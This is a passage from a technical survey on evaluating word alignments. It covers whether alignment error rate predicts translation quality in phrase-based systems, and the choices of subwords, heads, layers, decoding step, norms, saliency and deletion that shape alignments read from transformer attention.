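In *A Comparison of Alignment Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, Och and Ney made an early check of whether AER predicts translation quality. They built three translation systems for German and English conversations about appointments and travel, aligning the training text with Model 1 for the first, a hidden Markov model for the second and Model 4 for the third. In a separate alignment test, with English as the source language, the best versions of these aligners had AERs of 0.160, 0.080 and 0.065 respectively.

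Human graders found that translation error rates fell from 22.2% to 19.3% to 16.8% as the alignments improved. But an automatic measure, which counts the word edits needed to turn the output into a reference translation, changed little (49.8%, 47.7% and 48.6%). With three systems and 147 test sentences, the evidence for a link is suggestive at most.

Later researchers had noticed that large improvements in AER often brought only small improvements in BLEU. In 2006, Lopez and Resnik investigated this in *Word-Based Alignment, Phrase-Based Translation* by making alignments worse in a controlled way. They aligned over a million Chinese–English sentence pairs from the news with GIZA++. Then they split the same text into 10, 100 or 1,000 pieces, aligned each piece separately and joined the results. Smaller pieces gave worse alignments because the aligner had less text to learn from. Precision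 and recall fell together and the number of links stayed similar, so all the usual scores ranked the alignments in the same order.

Lopez and Resnik trained a phrase-based system on each alignment. They also tried adding a feature based on IBM Model 1, which scores a translation by how well all its words go with all the source words, without using the alignment.

| Pieces | AER | BLEU | BLEU with the Model 1 feature |
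| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.226 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| 10 | 0.277 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| 100 | 0.355 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.386 | 25.9 | 26.7 |

Lower AER went with higher BLEU, but the effect was small. An increase of 0.16 in AER, much larger than the usual difference between competing aligners, reduced BLEU by 2.1 points, or by 1.2 points with the extra feature.

Part of the reason seems to be that a phrase-based system can do without many of the alignment links. When Lopez and Resnik had each system list its 1,000 best translations per sentence and picked the ones closest to the references, even the system with the worst alignment reached 37.4. So its phrase table still contained good translations, but the system had trouble choosing them. With a million sentence pairs, even a poor aligner will align most of the common phrases correctly at least once.

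### How closely AER tracks BLEU

Lopez and Resnik varied the quality of one kind of alignment. Fraser and Marcu tested AER on different kinds, some with many links and some with few, which researchers comparing aligners usually have to compare. They kept the text for training the translation system fixed and changed only its alignment. To vary alignment quality, they ran GIZA++ on pieces as small as a sixteenth of the text, or on up to eight times as much text, discarding the extra afterwards. They combined the two alignment directions using either union, intersection or Och and Ney's refined method.

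For each score, they computed r², the share of the variation in BLEU that a straight line through the points accounts for. An r² of 1 would mean that the score predicts BLEU perfectly. Below, "medium" means 8.4 million English words for French and 12.4 million for Arabic, and "large" means eight times as many.

| Task | Gold alignment | Score | r² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, medium | sure and possible | 1 − AER | 0.16 |
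| French, medium | sure and possible | balanced F | 0.20 |
| French, medium | sure only | balanced F | 0.67 |
| French, medium | sure and possible | F with α = 0.1 | 0.80 |
| French, medium | sure only | F with α = 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Arabic, medium | sure only | F with α = 0.1 | 0.93 |
| French, large | sure and possible | F with α = 0.2 | 0.62 |
| French, large | sure only | F with α = 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Arabic, large | sure only | F with α = 0.1 | 0.90 |
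| Romanian, small | sure only | F with α = 0.2 | 0.94 |

With an r² of 0.16, AER was a poor predictor of which French alignment would give the best translations. The researchers attribute this to the formula, which does not penalize an imbalance between precision and recall, and they recommend that people stop using AER.

Their own results don't fit that explanation very well. The balanced F-measure does penalize imbalance, but switching to it on the same gold alignment raised r² only from 0.16 to 0.20. It rose to 0.67 with their own Blinker annotation, which has only sure links. When all links are sure, 1 − AER equals the balanced F-measure, so AER also has an r² of 0.67 with that annotation, for the same translations. Much of AER's low r² on the Hansards set seems to have come from the huge number of possible links there.

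The higher r² values, from 0.80 up, need some caution because Fraser and Marcu chose the weight α using the same BLEU scores against which they then reported the fit. For each task, they tried nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one with the highest r². The results therefore describe how well the weighted measure fits systems they had already built. A test of prediction would choose α on one group of systems and apply it to another.

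A single parameter with nine possible values can't overfit very much, and the best α showed some stability. It was 0.1 for Arabic at both sizes and 0.4 for sure-only French at both sizes. But those two gold alignments followed the same annotation rules and still needed different weights. In a 2006 technical report on an earlier version of the work, Fraser and Marcu found that the best α for the medium French task with sure links was 0.6, which favours precision, while the published article gives 0.4, which favours recall. Even with a chosen weight, the large French task stayed at about 0.64, and Fraser and Marcu don't know why.

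### The effect of links to nothing

The example with the end token turns out to have a close counterpart in this literature. Davis, Xie and Small, in *All Links are not the Same*, repeated the French experiment with 30 translation systems: ten alignments of varying quality, each combined in three ways. Some of their alignments contained links to nothing, or null links. The translation program ignored null links, so adding or removing them could not change a single translation. They scored the alignments three times against the same BLEU results:

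| Treatment of null links | r² between 1 − AER and BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| Left as the aligner produced them | 0.72 |
| Removed | 0.87 |
| Added for every unlinked word | 0.08 |

AER predicts BLEU either well or not at all, depending on how one treats links that have no effect. Davis and colleagues suspect that null links also explain part of the low correlation that Fraser and Marcu found. A paper on attention that reports an AER without saying how it treated words that attended to an end token leaves out a detail that matters as much.

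The team also objects that choosing a new α for each task amounts to using a different measure each time. Their alternative counts every word equally, much as Melamed's agreement measure did. Without tuning, it reached 0.88 on the French data, against 0.72 for AER, though AER did as well once they removed the null links.

When the alignments being compared combined the two directions in the same way, all of the measures correlated well with translation quality, with r² between about 0.80 and 0.95. This agrees with what Lopez and Resnik saw. AER can rank alignments of the same kind, but it becomes unreliable for comparing different kinds, such as an intersection, which has few but safe links, and a union, which has many.

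### Translation systems that do better with a worse alignment

The kind of alignment matters because of how a phrase-based system collects its phrases. The system accepts a pair of word sequences only if no word inside the pair has a link to a word outside it. Suppose the alignment links both "habe" and "gelesen" to "read". Then any phrase pair containing "read" must also contain "habe", "gelesen" and everything between them. The shortest one available is "habe das Buch gelesen"–"read the book", which is of little use for sentences about letters or newspapers. If the aligner leaves "habe" unlinked, the system can also collect "gelesen"–"read". In general, an alignment with fewer links lets the system collect more phrases, both good and bad.

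Ayan and Dorr (2006), in *Going Beyond AER*, compared five ways of combining alignments. Three were simple: the union, the intersection, and grow-diag-final, which is similar to the refined method. The other two had learned from human alignments which links to keep. On Chinese–English text, with phrases of up to seven words, they found:

| Alignment | Precision | Recall | AER | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
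| Union | 58.3% | 84.5% | 0.316 | 23.3 |
| Grow-diag-final | 61.9% | 82.6% | 0.297 | 24.5 |
| Intersection | 94.8% | 53.6% | 0.312 | 24.8 |
| Learned, two inputs | 87.0% | 74.6% | 0.195 | 26.0 |
| Learned, four inputs | 87.8% | 80.5% | 0.159 | 26.1 |

The two lowest error rates go with the two highest BLEU scores, so AER is of some use here. But the union and the intersection differ by 1.5 BLEU points despite having almost the same AER. Their phrase tables also differ greatly in size, with 122,000 entries relevant to the test set for the union and about 3.5 million for the intersection.

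Ayan and Dorr then kept the same alignments, with the same error rates, but stopped the translation system from using phrases that begin or end with an unlinked word, which it normally allows. This reversed the ranking. The translation score for the alignment with the lowest AER fell from 26.1 to 22.7, because that alignment leaves many words unlinked, while the score for grow-diag-final fell only from 24.5 to 23.2. On Arabic–English, the score for the best alignment dropped from 46.7 to 40.1, more than three points below grow-diag-final.

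Ayan and Dorr proposed replacing AER with a measure that compares the phrases an alignment permits with those a human alignment permits. In a small example with three gold links, AER is 0.20 for a missing link and 0.14 for an extra, wrong link, so the wrong link looks like the smaller mistake. The phrase-based error rate is higher for the wrong link (0.50) than for the missing one (0.33), because a wrong link can block several good phrases. The new measure ranked the five Chinese alignments exactly as BLEU did in one setting, but it failed to do so for Arabic, and Ayan and Dorr doubted that anyone would find a direct correlation.

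Vilar, Popović and Ney (2006), in *AER*, went further and made alignments worse to get better translations. They worked on German and English, scoring alignments against the RWTH set. Some German verbs, such as "aussehen", split in two, and in "wie sieht es … aus ?" ("how about … ?") the particle "aus" can be ten words away from the rest of the verb. GIZA++ correctly linked "aus" to "about", so the system could extract "wie sieht es" paired with "how about" only as part of a phrase that spanned nearly the whole sentence. They therefore deleted links that were far from their neighbours. A second translation system builds sentences from pairs of one German word and a short English phrase. For that system, they reordered the German and forced the alignment into a form it could use, without crossing links.

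| Alignment | AER | BLEU, phrase-based system | BLEU, word-pair system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.208 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| Distant links deleted | 0.242 | 24.8 | 14.8 |
| Fitted to the word-pair system | 0.264 | 24.5 | 19.4 |

Each change raised the AER, improved the system it was meant for, and hurt the other system. The gain for the phrase-based system was tiny and did not show up in other measures of translation quality, so most of the evidence comes from the word-pair system. The F-measure also fell in both cases, so it would not have predicted the gains either.

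Unlike Fraser and Marcu, Vilar and colleagues still think AER measures alignment quality adequately. They say a person looking at the alignments would agree with its ranking. They think the mismatch is between the alignment and the translation system, because a correct link can make the system translate worse. This seems the better reading of the evidence, at least for gold alignments without too many possible links. AER measures agreement with annotators, and a translation system may need something else.

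### A separate check for each use

These studies also contradict each other. Fraser and Marcu's best weights favour recall, while Ayan and Dorr got better translations from alignments with high precision. The amount of training text may explain much of the difference. In *Statistical Analysis of Alignment Characteristics for Phrase-based Machine Translation* (2010), Lambert, Petitrenaud and colleagues produced ten alignments for each of five tasks. Three used Spanish–English text of 0.55, 2.7 and 34.6 million words, and two used a small Chinese–English collection of travel phrases. With the largest text, higher recall went with higher BLEU, and higher precision with lower BLEU. The relationship tended to be the opposite with the small Chinese–English text.

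That makes sense, because losing phrases to extra links hurts a system more when it has little text, and Ayan and Dorr had used much less text than Fraser and Marcu. But most of the correlations outside the largest task were too weak to be statistically significant. Lambert and colleagues tested about a dozen properties of alignments, including precision and recall, and none correlated significantly with BLEU on all five tasks.

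The clearest case comes from an experiment that held the language pair, the text and the gold alignment constant and changed only the purpose. Stymne, Tiedemann and Nivre (2014), in *Estimating Word Alignment Quality for SMT Reordering Tasks*, made 25 alignments of the same two million German–English sentence pairs. They used each to build a phrase-based translation system. They also used each to learn rules for moving German words into English order before translation, so that "gelesen" would come before "das Buch". In a third experiment they reordered the German training text itself, in the hope of aligning it better the second time. These are the correlations with BLEU (as r, so that negative values are possible):

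| Use of the alignment | Precision | Recall | Best α | Correlation with best α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building the translation system | −0.25 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| Learning reordering rules | 0.74 | −0.27 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| Reordering text for a second alignment | 0.83 | −0.58 | 0.8 | 0.86 |

Intersection alignments gave the worst translation systems but some of the best reordering rules. Stymne and colleagues suggest that, for learning these rules, it matters more that the crossings in the alignment are correct than that they are complete, since a few reliable examples of a verb moving forward are enough. A researcher who chose an alignment for reordering by a recall-weighted score, because that score predicted translation quality, would have chosen a bad one. Stymne and colleagues too chose α by looking at the results.

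So researchers cannot assume that a score against human links is a good proxy in general. They have to check it against the outcome that matters for each use, preferably on systems that were not used to choose the score.

### Useful links and faithful links

Everyone in this debate could measure translation quality separately from alignment error rate. They could change the alignment, rebuild the translation system and measure its BLEU score. This works because a phrase-based system is built from the alignment, so changing the links can change the translations.

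Links are read from attention weights after the model has produced its translation, so editing them doesn't change the translation. In the example, dropping the two links to the end token lowers the AER from 0.40 to 0.25 but leaves BLEU unchanged. If neural models with a lower attention AER also translated better, a third factor, such as longer training, could be responsible for both. The results from phrase-based systems can't settle whether one is, because they concern a different use of the links.

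Even if alignment error rate correlated perfectly with BLEU, the correlation would not show whether an alignment is faithful to the model that produced it. For example, GIZA++ had linked "aus" to "about", and this link belonged to the most probable alignment under the model. Vilar and colleagues deleted such links. The resulting alignments were less accurate records of what the aligner had computed and agreed less with human annotators, but they were slightly more useful for translation.

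Fraser and Marcu tested AER as a proxy for translation quality by comparing it with BLEU. To test it as a proxy for faithfulness in the same way, a researcher would need to replace BLEU with an independent measurement of how much each source word contributed to each output word. They would need these measurements for many models, or for many ways of reading links from the weights, and would then check whether the links with lower AER matched the measurements better.

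## Turning attention weights into alignment links

A transformer computes many grids of attention weights for one sentence pair, whereas a gold alignment has one set of links. To compare them, a researcher needs an extraction rule, a series of choices about subwords, heads, layers and decoding steps that turns the weights into links. These choices can greatly change AER even though the model and its translations stay the same. Under different extraction rules, six-layer transformers translating German to English have had AERs from 21% to 94% against the RWTH gold alignments.

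### Merging subwords and heads

Translation models usually split rarer words into shorter pieces called subwords, but annotators link whole words, so the researcher has to merge the pieces again. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) adds up the weights over the pieces of a source word and averages them over the pieces of a target word, as *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) did. The weights for each target word still sum to 1.

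Suppose the model splits "gelesen" into "gel" and "esen". When it predicts "read", it puts a weight of 0.35 on "habe", 0.30 on "gel" and 0.25 on "esen", so "habe" has the largest weight. Merging the two subwords adds their weights, which gives "gelesen" 0.55 and links it to "read", as a person would. Subwords may also make attention harder to interpret. Ghader and Monz found that attention in their models aligned words about as well as GIZA++, but Ding and colleagues found a gap of more than 20 points in a similar kind of model. They attribute most of the difference to subwords, which Ghader and Monz had avoided.

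Kobayashi and colleagues' main model has six decoder layers with four heads each, so every sentence pair has 24 grids. The usual rule is to average the heads within each layer, which leaves six grids.

Finally, each target word gets a link to the source word with the largest weight. This discards the size of the weight. "Book" gets the same link whether "Buch" has a weight of 0.70 or 0.30, as long as no other source word has a larger weight. Like GIZA++, this method links each generated word to at most one source word. If the largest weight falls on the end token, Kobayashi and colleagues leave the word unlinked.

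### Choosing a layer and a decoding step

For the running example, force decoding goes like this:

| Step | Word going in | Word to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | start marker | I |
| 2 | I | read |
| 3 | read | the |
| 4 | the | book |
| 5 | book | . |

A decoder-output alignment finds the source of "book" from the attention weights at step 4, where the model predicts "book". A decoder-input alignment uses the weights at step 5, when "book" has gone into the decoder and the model is predicting the full stop. Both use the same grid, but the decoder-input alignment takes each word's links from one row lower.

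The alignment links depend on which layer the attention weights come from. In one of Kobayashi and colleagues' examples, the model has just received "a" and is about to output "student". Heads in the earlier layers put their weight on "ein", the counterpart of "a", and heads in the later layers put theirs on "Schüler", the counterpart of "student". Using an early layer to align the decoder's output words would therefore link "student" to "ein", and most other words would be off by one in the same way.

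Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, made the same observation independently and named the decoder-input reading SHIFT-ATT. Their error rates by layer, next to those that Li and colleagues had found with the decoder-output reading, show how differently the layers behave (AER in percent, German to English):

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
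| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, decoder-output | 88.4 | 72.1 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 94.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, decoder-input | 31.5 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 55.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

Li and colleagues concluded that attention in deep models may almost fail to capture word alignment. Even their best layer did slightly worse than a simple statistic that links words occurring together unusually often in the training text, which uses no translation model and has an AER of 53.0. They suggested that the lowest layers were still building a representation of each word. The later results explain those layers better. The layers seem to align words quite well, but they align the words that have just been fed into the model. This doesn't explain the poor score of layer 6. Chen and colleagues guess that layer 5 has already found the source word, so layer 6 can collect other information.

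They also tested directly which word a decoder state represents. For each layer, they trained a small network to map the state back to a word's input vector, then checked whether the nearest word in the sentence was the right one. The networks recovered the input word more than 98% of the time at every layer, but recovered the word to be predicted at most 83.5% of the time at any layer. In the lowest layers, the word to be predicted was hard to recover by any method they tried.

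Chen and colleagues compare SHIFT-ATT with the usual decoder-output reading, which takes the weights from the second-to-last layer. SHIFT-ATT lowers the AER from 33.3 to 20.9 for German to English, from 27.5 to 17.1 for French to English, and from 33.6 to 27.4 for Romanian to English. It reads the weights one step later and also takes them from layer 3 instead of layer 5. With the later step but still layer 5, the German-to-English AER would be 80.5. When the weights are averaged over all six layers, the later step raises the AER from 40.9 to 54.7.

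The best layer can also shift during training. Early on, layers 3 and 4 of Chen and colleagues' model aligned the decoder's input word, and layers 5 and 6 aligned its output word. As translation improved, layer 4 switched to the output word, and layers 1 and 2 began to align the input word. So a rule such as "use layer 4" can give different results for the same model at different points in training.

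### Measuring the vectors as well as the weights

All these rules treat the attention weight as a measure of how much a source word contributes. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the contribution depends on both the weight and the vector it multiplies, so a word with a large weight but a very short vector contributes almost nothing.

If *x_j* is the encoder's vector for source position *j*, the head first turns it into a value vector and then multiplies the weighted sum of these by an output matrix. Because matrix multiplication is linear, the output matrix can go inside the sum:

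$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_j W^V + b^V)\Big) W^O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

The head's output is therefore a sum of vectors α*f*(*x*), one per source position. Kobayashi and colleagues measure each position by the length, or norm, of its vector, ‖α*f*(*x*)‖. Suppose the end token has a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of norm 0.05, and "Buch" has a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of norm 2. The end token's weight is four times that of "Buch", but the norm of its weighted vector is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, a tenth of the 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for "Buch".

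Large attention weights often fall on tokens with short vectors. In the translation models, the end token tends to follow this pattern, so many of its links disappear when norms are used. In BERT, a language model that Kobayashi and colleagues also examined, the more weight the token that separates two passages receives, the shorter its vector tends to be (rank correlation −0.69). Rarer words in BERT also tend to have longer vectors.

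To combine the heads in a layer, they add the heads' vectors for each source word and take the norm of the total. They trained the German–English model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, used the same setup to test two more changes to the weight-based rule. One counts heads more heavily if the prediction is more sensitive to them. The other sets the weights on the end token and the final punctuation mark to zero, so that the largest remaining weight determines the link. The table gives AER in percent.

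| Extraction rule | Decoder-output | Decoder-input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, average AER of the six layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weights, best layer, heads by importance | 47.6 | 27.1 |
| Weights, best layer, final tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Weights, best layer, both changes | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| Norms, average AER of the six layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Norms, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |

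For comparison, fast_align has an AER of 28.4 on this test and GIZA++ has 21.0. Depending on which row and column one picks, one could report that this model's attention hardly resembles word alignment or that it nearly matches the best statistical aligner.

Norms seem to be more robust than weights. When Kobayashi and colleagues doubled the number of heads to eight, the AER of decoder-input alignments extracted from weights rose from 29.8 to 38.7 and varied a lot between training runs, while the AER of those extracted from norms rose only from 25.0 to 26.3.

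The norm is also closer to the model's computation, since it measures the terms that the head adds up. But a long vector may have little effect on the prediction. Two source words could contribute long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel, or a vector could point in a direction that doesn't affect the choice between "book" and "letter". The cross-attention output is also added to the decoder's running state, which may be much larger. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) includes that running state and the rescaling that follows, and improves on earlier norm-based measures by at least 2.6 points of AER on average. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), Gema, Alex and Minervini likewise object to judging heads in large language models by where they read while ignoring what they write. They score heads by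 their contribution to the logits, the numbers from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word.

### Weights that come too late

The decoder-input alignment has the lower AER in every comparison between best layers above, but it can't explain why the model chose the word being aligned. The model chose "book" at step 4, before it computed the weights at step 5, so those weights can't have caused the choice.

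Under force decoding, the model might have preferred "novel" to "book" at step 4, but a low layer can still match "book" with "Buch" at step 5. The link then agrees with the annotators even though the model would have got the word wrong. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, which arises because the input words are always correct under force decoding, while the decoder may fail to predict the correct output words.

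Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore say that the decoder-input setting explains less about how source words influence the output. In their view, it shows how similarly the model can represent a target word and its source counterpart. They use the decoder-output alignment for their analysis, although its AER is 18 points worse.

Chen and colleagues describe SHIFT-ATT as a "pure interpretation method" and conclude that attention weights capture accurate word alignments. Their results support this well if it means that the weights contain information about which words correspond, but it doesn't follow that the weights show how the model arrived at each word. The weights at step 5 affect the prediction of the full stop and perhaps of later words. To use the weights as an explanation, one would have to link them to those words, and the AER would be very high.

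As Ding and colleagues pointed out, the decoder-output weights are the same whether the model goes on to write "have" or "read", so they can at best show what information the model was collecting when it chose the word. They could still be part of the cause of that choice, but the decoder-input weights could not. The decoder-input alignment can therefore be ruled out as an explanation of the word, but AER does not detect this and gives it the better score.

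For some uses, it is fine to align a word after generating it. Chen and colleagues also tried the links in a translation system that follows a user's dictionary. After generating each word, the system checks whether that word is aligned to a source word in the dictionary and, if so, replaces it with the required translation. For German to English, the dictionary raised BLEU from 32.3 to 33.7 with decoder-output links and to 34.3 with SHIFT-ATT.

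### Saliency and deletion

Other methods measure how the probability of a particular target word depends on each source word. They can give different results for "have" and "read", even at the same step, and they don't require choosing a layer or head.

Ding and colleagues use gradients. A model represents each source word by a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient gives, for each of those numbers, how fast the probability of the target word changes when that number changes. Their saliency score multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products:

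$$\psi(x_j, y_i) = \frac{\partial P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}{\partial e_j} \cdot e_j$$

Suppose the embedding *e_j* of "Buch" were (2, −1) and the gradient for "book" were (0.10, 0.04). The score would be 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, so the probability of "book" would drop by roughly 0.16 if the embedding of "Buch" shrank to zero. This estimate uses the slope at only one point, and in a transformer the slope can change quickly. On German to English, plain saliency had an AER of 77.7, far worse than the 53.4 of attention in the last layer. Ding and colleagues then made 30 copies of the input, added random noise to the embeddings and averaged the scores, a technique called SmoothGrad. This reduced the AER to 36.4. Averaging attention weights over noisy copies did not help (55.8), so the improvement did not come from smoothing alone.

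The sign of the saliency score matters. An earlier method ignored it and gave the German word "nur" ("only") a high score for the English word "should" in a sentence whose reference translation leaves "nur" out. With the sign included, the score was strongly negative, meaning that "nur" had made "should" less likely. Ding and colleagues drop words with negative scores because people only link words that translate each other. This is right for word alignment, but someone who wants to know why the model gave "should" a low probability would want to know about "nur", and a method that reported it would score lower on the alignment evaluation.

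Li and colleagues measure the drop in probability instead of estimating it. They replace the embedding of one source word with zeros, run the model again and compute

$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x \text{ with } e_j = 0)$$

If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.60 normally, 0.10 without "Buch" and 0.55 without "gelesen", the scores are the drops of 0.50 and 0.05, so "book" is linked to "Buch". This is an intervention because it changes the input and measures the result. It needs one extra run for every source word, whereas attention needs none. The method's AER was 42.8, compared with 54.0 for attention at its best layer.

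The same test works on the target prefix. Li and colleagues call a target word "contributed from source" if deleting some source word lowers its probability more than deleting any single prefix word does, and "contributed from target" if the reverse holds. About 70% of the words were contributed from source.

| German to English, AER in percent | All words | Source-driven | Prefix-driven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
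| Deletion | 42.8 | 33.9 | 65.2 |
| fast_align | 27.1 | 22.6 | 38.5 |

Prefix-driven words are harder for fast_align too, so some of them are probably just difficult to align. But the gap between these words and the rest is twice as large for deletion. For example, the model translated a Chinese sentence as "Zheng He is a world famous navigator". Chinese has no articles, and the gold alignment leaves "a" unlinked. When only source words are considered, deletion links "a" to the word for "navigator". When the prefix is included, "is" matters most for "a". The link to "navigator" is an error of the extraction rule, which requires a source word for every target word even when the model relied mainly on the English it had already produced.

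For source-driven words, the model translated better when the deletion link agreed with the annotators. Its first choice differed from the reference word 24% of the time when the link was correct and 38% of the time when it was wrong. For prefix-driven words, the difference was smaller, with rates of 26% and 32%. This fits the assumption that a model that translates "Buch" correctly has relied on "Buch", although difficult passages could also cause both wrong links and wrong translations.

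Li and colleagues also carried out the evaluation that Ding and colleagues had found too expensive, in which people aligned the model's own translations of 200 Chinese sentences. Deletion had a lower AER than fast_align on these translations (20.4 against 25.2), whereas fast_align had done better on the reference translations of the full Chinese–English test set (36.6 against 41.8). Scores from the two tests aren't comparable, because the sentences and gold links differ. But the change in ranking suggests that force decoding puts methods that depend on the model at a disadvantage, since they have to account for words that the model would not have generated.

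Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods because they could not tell whether an error came from the model, the method or ambiguity in the alignment. They recommend tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject–verb agreement. Researchers have continued to use AER this way. *LaTIM* (2025) uses it, with the same German–English gold alignments, to compare ways of interpreting Mamba models, which have no attention.

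### Why two papers rank deletion and attention differently

Li and colleagues found deletion better than attention. Chen and colleagues tested the same method on the same German–English sentences and found it worse, even without their one-step shift:

| German to English, AER in percent | Attention, decoder-output | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, best layer (4) | 54.0 | 42.8 |
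| Chen and colleagues, second-to-last layer (5) | 33.3 | 38.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, weights averaged over all layers | 40.9 | 38.1 |

The papers' results differ mostly for attention, by more than 20 points, compared with less than 5 for deletion. The choice of layer alone can't explain this, because Li and colleagues had already picked the layer most favourable to attention. If they had used layer 5, as Chen and colleagues did, the AER for attention would have been 82.4.

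The test data are unlikely to be responsible either, since fast_align has similar scores in both papers (26.6 and 28.5). That leaves differences in how the two teams trained their models and prepared the text, and perhaps in how they handled the end token. Kobayashi and colleagues used a model configuration and training text much like those of Chen and colleagues. They got 47.7 at the best layer, and masking the final tokens lowered this to 39.3. So the end token could account for a good part of the gap, but none of these papers isolates the cause.

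In Chen and colleagues' own results, attention beats deletion if one knows to use layer 5 but loses if one averages the layers. Comparing deletion with their headline figure of 20.9 is no fairer, because that figure comes from weights computed after the model has received the target word, while deletion measures what affected the prediction of that word.

A lower AER also doesn't make attention a better explanation of the model. An attention weight on "Buch" is only a reason to suspect that the model depended on "Buch" to predict "book". If deleting "Buch" lowers the probability of "book" from 0.60 to 0.10, then the model did depend on it, whether or not the annotators linked the two words.

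### Choosing the layer without human links

The second-to-last layer became the usual choice after *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (2019). According to Chen and colleagues, that paper found the layer by computing the alignment error rate (AER) of every layer on the test set. Kobayashi and colleagues' "best layer" also depends on AER. Ding and colleagues tuned SmoothGrad's noise level on 30 test sentences and marked the affected results.

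Picking the best of six layers on 508 sentence pairs probably doesn't inflate the score much through luck, because the layers differ by tens of points. The greater problem is that choosing the layer that agrees best with people partly produces the finding that attention agrees with people. The other five layers also helped to compute the translation, and their weights agree less with people.

Chen and colleagues select the layer without gold links. They train one model for each translation direction and extract an alignment from every layer of both, which makes 36 pairs of alignments. They compute the AER of each pair, treating one alignment as gold, and keep the two layers whose alignments have the lowest AER. For German and English, these were the third layer of each model, with an AER of 34.2. Later evaluation against the gold alignment confirmed that layer 3 was best in both directions,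 with AERs of 20.9 and 25.7. Layer 3 was also selected for the other language pairs.

Choosing the layers on which the two models agree best keeps the test labels out of the choice, and aligners should be selected this way. But agreement doesn't make a layer a better explanation. The two models translate in opposite directions and have little in common except the sentence pair, so the layers that agree best will be those that reflect which words correspond, whether or not those layers affected the output.

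Kobayashi and colleagues tried choosing the layer whose vectors α*f*(*x*) are longest on average, a criterion closer to the computation. This gave an AER of 25.0 for the decoder-input alignment, as good as the best layer, but 83.0 for the decoder-output alignment. They don't explain the difference, but a simple explanation is that the criterion picks the same layer both times, apparently layer 2, because average vector length doesn't depend on how the links are read. So the layer where cross-attention adds the most mainly attends to the source word matching the word just fed into the decoder. A researcher who selected layers by AER on decoder-output links would have discarded that layer.

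Symmetrization combines the alignments from the two translation directions. With SHIFT-ATT, it reduced the German–English AER to 17.9, about the same as GIZA++ (17.8) in the same experiments. The French–English AER fell from about 17 to 6.6, presumably because symmetrization removes doubtful links, which helps on the Hansards set. But the combined alignment draws on two models, one for each direction, and neither model computed it, so it can't be a faithful explanation of either one's translation.

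There is some evidence that the best rule for matching human links differs from the best rule for matching the parts of the input a model relies on. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared cross-attention with the effect of blanking out parts of a recording. Averaging the weights over heads and layers improved the match, but attention still captured only about half of the input's relevance. In Chen and colleagues' text models, averaging over layers made the match with human links worse. The difference between speech and text may explain these results, so a proper test would apply both measures to the same models.

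The same choices arise in current systems. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses attention in the language model Gemma-4 to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. The system accepts a new word only if the attention for that word points to source words the speaker has already finished. To find suitable heads, Fuxa and Macháček had another language model align example sentences, then kept the eight heads per language pair whose largest weights best matched those links. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, had found that only a small fraction of heads align words this way. The system averages the eight heads' weights, smooths the result along the source sentence and takes the largest weight. In a diagnostic sample, 81% of the attention fell on other parts of the prompt, including the translation so far, so the system was choosing the largest weight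 from the 17% that fell on the source text.

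## What the model is doing where attention and human alignment differ

Suppose a model translates "ich habe das Buch gelesen ." as "I read the book .", and the largest weight for "book" falls on "das". The gold alignment links "book" to "Buch", so this counts as an error under AER. The model may have relied on the wrong German word and produced "book" by chance. The researcher may have misread the weights, because the encoder had stored information about "Buch" at the position of "das". Or the model may have predicted "book" mostly from the preceding English words, in which case no link to a German word describes what happened. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have examined where attention and the gold alignment disagree and what else the model does in those places.

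### Scores that go word by word

Koehn and Knowles define two scores for comparing attention with a reference alignment. The match score is the share of output words whose highest-weighted source word is the one in the reference alignment. If the reference links an output word to n source words, those words must have the n highest weights. The probability mass score is the total attention weight on the linked source words, averaged over the output words. Both scores skip output words that have no link.

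Ghader and Monz use a third score, the attention loss. It spreads a weight of 1 evenly over the linked source words and computes the cross-entropy between that and the model's weights:

$$L(y_t) = -\frac{1}{|A_t|} \sum_{j \in A_t} \log \alpha_{tj}$$

Here *A_t* is the set of source words linked to target word *t*, and α_tj is the attention weight on source word *j*. With made-up weights and natural logarithms, the three scores look like this:

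| Output word | Weights on linked words | Largest other weight | Match | Mass | Attention loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| book | Buch 0.70 | 0.10 | yes | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| read | habe 0.30, gelesen 0.35 | 0.20 | yes | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| read | habe 0.05, gelesen 0.60 | 0.20 | no | 0.65 | 1.75 |

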